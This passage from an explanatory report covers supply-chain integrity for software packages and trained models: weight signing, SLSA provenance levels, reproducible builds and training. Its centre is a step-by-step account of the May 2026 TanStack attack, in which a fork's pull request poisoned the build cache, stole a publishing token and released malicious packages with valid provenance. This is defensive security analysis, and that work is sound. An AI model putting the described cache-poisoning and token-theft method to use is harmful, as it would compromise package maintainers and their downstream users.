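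A developer can add a signed statement about the training data, but the signature shows only who made the statement. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently provide a cryptographic link between training data records and the finished model.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature would also cover any change an insider made between training and release. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which would expose a change between the two.

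### Copied models and altered models

No public incident found up to early December 2026 shows attackers altering a model's weights or training data through a subverted tool. The documented cases involve copying or access. Attackers stole a proprietary model from a healthcare company, and intruders on a Ray cluster could have read an archive of models and datasets. Kliukovkin cites a survey that lists replaced models and compromised model-sharing sites, but describes no case in which the attackers worked through remote-access or orchestration software.

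One reason for the lack of cases may be that attackers can sell a stolen key within hours but profit from an altered model only if someone can exploit its changed behaviour.

A model with a few changed weights may still answer almost every question normally, so normal answers are weak evidence that no one has altered it. An owner who kept no hashes from the end of training has nothing to compare the weights with. After an intrusion on its Ray cluster, Larkmoor could check its weights within an hour if it had signed them when training finished and kept the signing key off the cluster. To check the training data as well, it would need hashes of the data from before the first training job read it.

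## Build provenance and the TanStack attack

A valid signature on Larkmoor's customer package does not show whether Larkmoor built it from its own source code. Build provenance is meant to provide that information through a signed record of the build system, source and workflow used to make a package.

### What a provenance record contains

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an open standard that grades how trustworthy a build and its provenance record are. It also defines a common format for the record. Larkmoor's record for one release of its package might look like this:

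| Part of the record | Larkmoor's entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The hash of the finished package |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, on a runner that GitHub hosts |
| Source repository | Larkmoor's repository on GitHub, main branch |
| Workflow | The release workflow file |
| Inputs | The exact version of the source code, and the packages the build downloaded, as far as the builder knows them |
| Run | A number identifying this run, with its start and finish times |

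A customer's installer can compare these entries with the expected values. The hash ties the record to one file, so an attacker cannot attach the record to another package.

The list of downloaded packages may be incomplete even at SLSA's highest level. The record also omits reads from or writes to a build cache, where jobs store files so that later jobs don't have to download them. SLSA treats the cache as part of the builder, so trusting the builder means trusting its cache.

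### The SLSA build levels

SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above level 0, which carries no guarantees. At level 1, a provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the main repository.

At level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, which signs the record. Customers can then detect changes made after the build and packages that never went through the pipeline. The attackers who altered Axios published their two versions by hand with a stolen token, so they could not have produced a record from the project's own pipeline. An installer that required that record would have rejected both versions.

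Level 3 covers tampering during the build. The service must prevent one build from affecting another, even within the same project. It must also keep the signing key away from the build steps that developers write. Level 2 requires neither. If Larkmoor's test job could leave files for its release job to use, those files could change the package and the release could still have a correct level 2 record.

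At level 2, customers therefore rely on everyone who can influence the project's pipeline, while at level 3 they rely on the company that runs the build service.

A SLSA level applies to one package, not to its dependencies. Larkmoor's package could reach level 3 while including a library that somebody had altered. According to SLSA, requiring the same level of every dependency would have forced projects to wait for all their suppliers before making any progress.

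### The attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack makes tools for building web applications, including a package with more than 12 million downloads a week, by Socket's count. On the day of the attack, the project published an account by Tanner Linsley, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The account describes three weaknesses that the attacker had to combine.

The attacker first got outside code to run with the project's permissions. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a pull request, usually from a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository. On 10 May the attacker made a fork of TanStack's Router repository and renamed it to keep it out of searches for forks. The next morning they opened a pull request and described it in the title as a simplification of part of the build.

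TanStack's main test workflow required a maintainer's approval before running a new contributor's code, and no maintainer approved the attacker's. But a second workflow, which measured the size of the built packages, used a GitHub trigger that skips this approval and gives the job the project's own permissions. The trigger is safe for simple tasks such as labelling a pull request, but this workflow built the proposed code and so ran whatever the attacker had put in it.

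The attacker's code then planted altered files in the project's build cache for another job to use, a technique called cache poisoning. Each cache entry has a label calculated from the project's list of dependencies, and the attacker chose the label that TanStack's release job would look up. GitHub saved the 1.1 GB entry at 11:29 UTC.

Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow had seen part of the danger and given the job read-only access to the repository. That restriction did not apply to the cache, because the runner saves cache entries with a separate internal token. GitHub also let jobs triggered by outsiders share a cache with jobs on the main branch.

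Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache entry, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch. The entry remained in the cache for almost eight hours.

At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The release job restored the poisoned files and ran them. The malware in them searched the memory of the program that runs GitHub's jobs and copied the identity token that the workflow needed to publish on npm. It then used the token to publish altered packages itself. A second merge at 19:16 started another release job, which restored the same files.

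The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages between 19:20:39 and 19:26:14, and all of them had valid provenance. The attacker did not need a stored npm token, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that nobody had modified the release workflow.

The malware broke the tests in both release jobs, so TanStack's workflow skipped its own publishing step and failed. But by then the malware had published the packages.

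*TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) reports that a tool called Depi had mapped the whole attack route on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, and alerted its users. Carta's company sells Depi, and the article mentions no warning to TanStack. The claim is plausible because the researcher Adnan Khan had documented this kind of cache attack in 2024. Carta's timeline of the attack is less reliable than TanStack's, which is based on GitHub's and npm's records. Carta puts the pull request at about 19:14, minutes before the malicious packages appeared. The difference matters to anyone investigating a similar attack, because the changes TanStack's maintainers merged that evening were harmless.

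An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50. TanStack's postmortem gives this as about 20 minutes after publication, but in its timeline the first upload was half an hour earlier. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It also could not remove most of the versions, because npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on. People could still install them for hours longer, until npm's staff took them down.

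### The spread to other projects

The malware looked up which other packages its victim maintained, then published altered versions of them. Wiz's *TanStack and other packages compromised in supply chain attack* describes about six hours of malicious releases and attributes them to TeamPCP, the group behind the attack on LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted roughly 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI.

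Several of the compromised packages belonged to AI companies. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) lists packages from the French model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, whose software checks a model's inputs and outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* identifies the altered PyPI releases as mistralai 2.4.6 and guardrails-ai 0.10.1. A team like Larkmoor could easily have installed either one.

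The attack also harmed companies that only used TanStack's packages. Besides the theft from OpenAI's repositories, it led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. The company hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm, to do an independent audit.

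### One malicious package and six checks

Version 1.161.9 of TanStack's "history" package was one of the 84 malicious versions. The table shows how it would have fared in six checks by a cautious customer.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Pass | The malware signed with the release job's real identity token |
| Does the record list the expected repository? | Pass | The job really ran in TanStack's Router repository |
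| Does it list the expected workflow? | Pass | The job really was the release workflow, on the main branch |
| Did the run succeed? | Fail | The tests broke and the run ended in failure |
| Was the cache isolated from other builds? | Fail | The release job restored files that an outsider's job had saved |
| Does an independent rebuild give the same package? | Fail, if the build is reproducible | The source on the main branch did not contain the malware, so a clean build would not either |

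An installer can check the signature, repository and workflow from the provenance record alone. All three were correct in the TanStack attack, so checking them more strictly would not have helped.

The failed run was public, and a customer could have found it using the run number in the provenance record. But standard tools for checking provenance don't look up how a run ended. This run also finished eight seconds after the package reached npm, so a tool that checked during those seconds would have found it still in progress. To catch such a failure reliably, a tool would have to hold back every new package until its run had finished.

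The cache check is harder for a customer because the record has no entry for the cache. The customer would have to look up the builder and find out whether it isolates builds from one another.

The last result is a prediction. A difference between a rebuild and the published package would be strong evidence of tampering only if untampered builds of the package are normally identical.

### Whether the attack defeated level 3

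StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines and was among the first to report the attack, said the packages carried valid level 3 provenance, and many reports repeated this. If the claim were true, the highest level of the standard would have failed against a chain of techniques that researchers had already published.

The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The signatures were valid, but GitHub's service had not isolated the builds from each other as level 3 requires. One build had poisoned another's cache, which carried the attacker's code into the second build, and the release job had exposed the identity used for signing. The project concluded that a service that met level 3 would have blocked this route.

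The text of the SLSA standard supports the reply that TanStack's build wasn't really level 3. A standards body does have an obvious interest in finding that its top level was never tested, and the same reply could excuse any failure. But SLSA's specification forbids cache poisoning by name and requires that a build give the same output whether or not it uses a cache. TanStack's release job plainly did not meet that rule, so the attack is not evidence that level 3 isolation fails.

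The mistake is evidence that people cannot easily tell which level they have. The level depends on the builder listed in the record, and a customer has to look up what that builder guarantees. If a company that specialises in build security got this wrong, most of npm's users probably would too. Those users also could not have got more than level 2 from npm's built-in provenance.

Level 3's main limit, which the SLSA project admits, is that a package can be malicious even when its build record is accurate, if an attacker's code ran inside the trusted build. The cache was only one way to get such code into a build. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the altered Trivy scanner as an ordinary step. On a level 3 service, a scanner in the same job as the build could not have reached the signing key, but it could have changed the package before the service recorded its hash, and the service would then have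 signed an accurate record of a tampered build.

The specification guarantees only that a "well-intentioned build" will run securely. A level 3 build can still send work to a machine outside the service's protection, such as the GPU machine in Larkmoor's office. The specification also does not cover the mistake that began the attack, which was running outsiders' code in a workflow with the project's permissions. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal any passwords such a workflow holds, without changing a package.

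According to the SLSA project, developers who want to reach level 3 on GitHub have to build through a shared workflow that they call but do not write. Their customers then depend on whoever controls that workflow. This is an improvement, since one carefully guarded workflow is easier to check than thousands, but an attacker who altered it could affect every project that calls it.

StepSecurity and the SLSA project agree on more than the headlines suggested. StepSecurity said that provenance shows which pipeline made a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended", and the SLSA project makes the same point at greater length.

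### GitHub's changes and a later attack

GitHub changed two of its defaults in June. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) announced a version of its standard download step that, by default, does not fetch a fork's proposed code into a workflow with the project's permissions. This would have stopped TanStack's size-measuring workflow from running the attacker's code. Developers can switch the protection off, and it does not cover workflows that fetch the code by other means or are triggered by other events, such as a comment on an issue.

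GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced the other change on 26 June. Jobs that an outsider can trigger can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This closes the route the TanStack attacker used, but it falls short of level 3 isolation because jobs that trusted developers start can still save files to that cache for a later release job to restore. Malware from an altered dependency might still spread between jobs this way.

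In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, a code generator. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. GitHub's new defaults evidently had not stopped attackers from publishing malicious packages with valid provenance.

### Other checks that could have helped

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds source records, which describe how a change entered the repository, including who was involved and whether the required reviews took place. These records would expose a maintainer, or someone using a stolen maintainer account, who added code without review. The specification cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency service, where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected money to themself. Source records would not have exposed the malicious TanStack packages,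 because the attacker's code never entered the main branch and every change that did was legitimate.

Rebuilding addresses that case. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent rebuilder takes the public source, builds it on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. A customer can install the rebuilder's copy instead. The poisoned cache existed only in TanStack's GitHub account, so it could not have affected a rebuilder elsewhere.

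Rebuilding has drawbacks, several of which the SLSA specification lists. Some builds produce slightly different files each time, for example because they include the date. A rebuilder that uses the same flawed build software as the original may be compromised by the same attack, and one that downloads the same altered dependency will reproduce the malware. Companies that keep their source code secret would have to show it to outsiders or run a second build system themselves. SLSA does not require reproducible builds at any current level, though it may include them in a future level 4.

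Fixed dependency versions protect customers better than they protected TanStack. A customer whose project listed exact versions would not have received the new releases on 11 May unless someone updated the list. According to Carta, TanStack's release job also installed from such a list, but it took the files from the poisoned store. Fixing the version doesn't protect against an altered file unless something checks the file's hash.

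The same advice applies to the ready-made actions in a workflow. After the Trivy attack, the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* urged projects to refer to each action by a fixed identifier that nobody can redirect. The drawback is that projects must then update the actions themselves. After GitHub's June change, for example, only projects that followed a movable version label were due to receive the safer download step automatically in July.

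A cooldown on new releases does not depend on provenance, so a valid provenance record could not have defeated it. A cooldown would have worked well here because researchers found the malware within an hour.

The SLSA project also recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, and suggests that one could have cut the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because an outsider reported the packages half an hour after the first upload. An alert would have warned TanStack only about half an hour earlier, and the longest delay was the wait for npm. Automatically suspending the project's right to publish at the first failure might have achieved more, and could have blocked half of the 84 versions. The second release job was still running when the first one failed, and more than five minutes passed before the second set of packages appeared.

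An alert of this kind also depends on the attacker being careless. TanStack calls the broken tests lucky and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. It also notes that once a project has set up publishing by identity token, nobody has to approve individual releases, so any code running in the workflow can publish. Requiring a maintainer to confirm each release would have stopped the attack even if the tests had not broken.

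TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned its actions to specific versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also plans to scan every proposed change for unsafe workflow settings. Turning off the caches makes builds slower but removes the route the attacker used, whatever GitHub's defaults are. The project has also considered restricting who may open pull requests, which would be a serious loss for software that depends on contributions from strangers.

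### A provenance record for a trained model

Training a model resembles a build, since a program turns inputs into a file that other people use. But source code explains much less about a model than about a package. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a fuller record for language models, in six parts:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
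- the software environment, including exact library versions
- training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds
- the type of chip and the versions of its drivers
- the start and end times, with hashes of the training log and the finished files

The developer signs the record and ties it to the model's hash. Larkmoor would also need an entry for the openly available model it started from, because its own model inherits whatever that model learned.

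Much of such a record is only the developer's word, as with any signed statement about training data. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that handles this sensibly by producing an inventory of a running AI system and marking each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The paper also warns against treating any signed record as proof that a system is safe.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that collects signed records from training through to deployment, which are meant to replace the developer's word with evidence. The prototype uses trusted hardware, meaning chips that can prove which program they are running, and logs that reveal later changes. Tests on two example pipelines suggest that the parts work together, but they are little evidence of how the prototype would perform in a large company's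 training run.

Provenance can show which datasets a developer was allowed to use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds mathematical proofs of which batches of data the training actually used. If an intruder on Larkmoor's cluster slipped in extra examples during training, such a proof should expose them, but it would not detect poisoned examples already in the approved dataset.

### Why training runs are hard to repeat

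An independent rebuild would be the most convincing check on a trained model, but even without tampering, two training runs with the same data, code and settings usually produce different weights, mainly because of rounding.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

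A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small processors and then combines the partial sums. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the order in which they are combined can differ between software libraries, and that different chips can give different results because of their design. The specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips combine numbers in their own way. They are also at least ten times faster for some calculations than the chips' general-purpose circuits, so few developers would stop using them to make a run repeatable.

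The differences start in the last digit and grow, because each training step builds on the result of the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a model's starting weights led to a vastly different final model. If Larkmoor retrained its model and got different weights, it could not tell from the comparison whether someone had tampered with the first run.

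*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes a deterministic run, which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, from a bitwise reproducible run, which gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. Bitwise reproducibility is much harder to achieve, but an outside auditor usually needs it because few auditors own a cluster identical to the developer's.

Both are now possible, at least for some developers. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the software that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end, so the developer of a leading model has found the drawbacks acceptable. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that handles different hardware by rewriting common operations so that every chip adds numbers in the same order.

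The Open-1B project goes further and lets outsiders audit any step of its training run on an ordinary processor or graphics card, so an auditor can check a few steps at random instead of paying to repeat the whole run. If the recorded data and settings reproduce the recorded result exactly, the developer ran that step as recorded. A small sample might still miss tampering in only a handful of steps, and an audit cannot show that the recorded data were harmless.

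Larkmoor rents its GPUs and may get a different model of chip next month, so it probably can't do a full rebuild. It could save hashes of the weights and data at regular points during training, which would at least narrow down when a change occurred. But it could not provide anything close to level 3 isolation on its current cluster, because another Ray job might alter the data or the weights partway through. For that, Larkmoor would have to run its final training on a cluster that no other job can use and sign the record on a machine outside that cluster.
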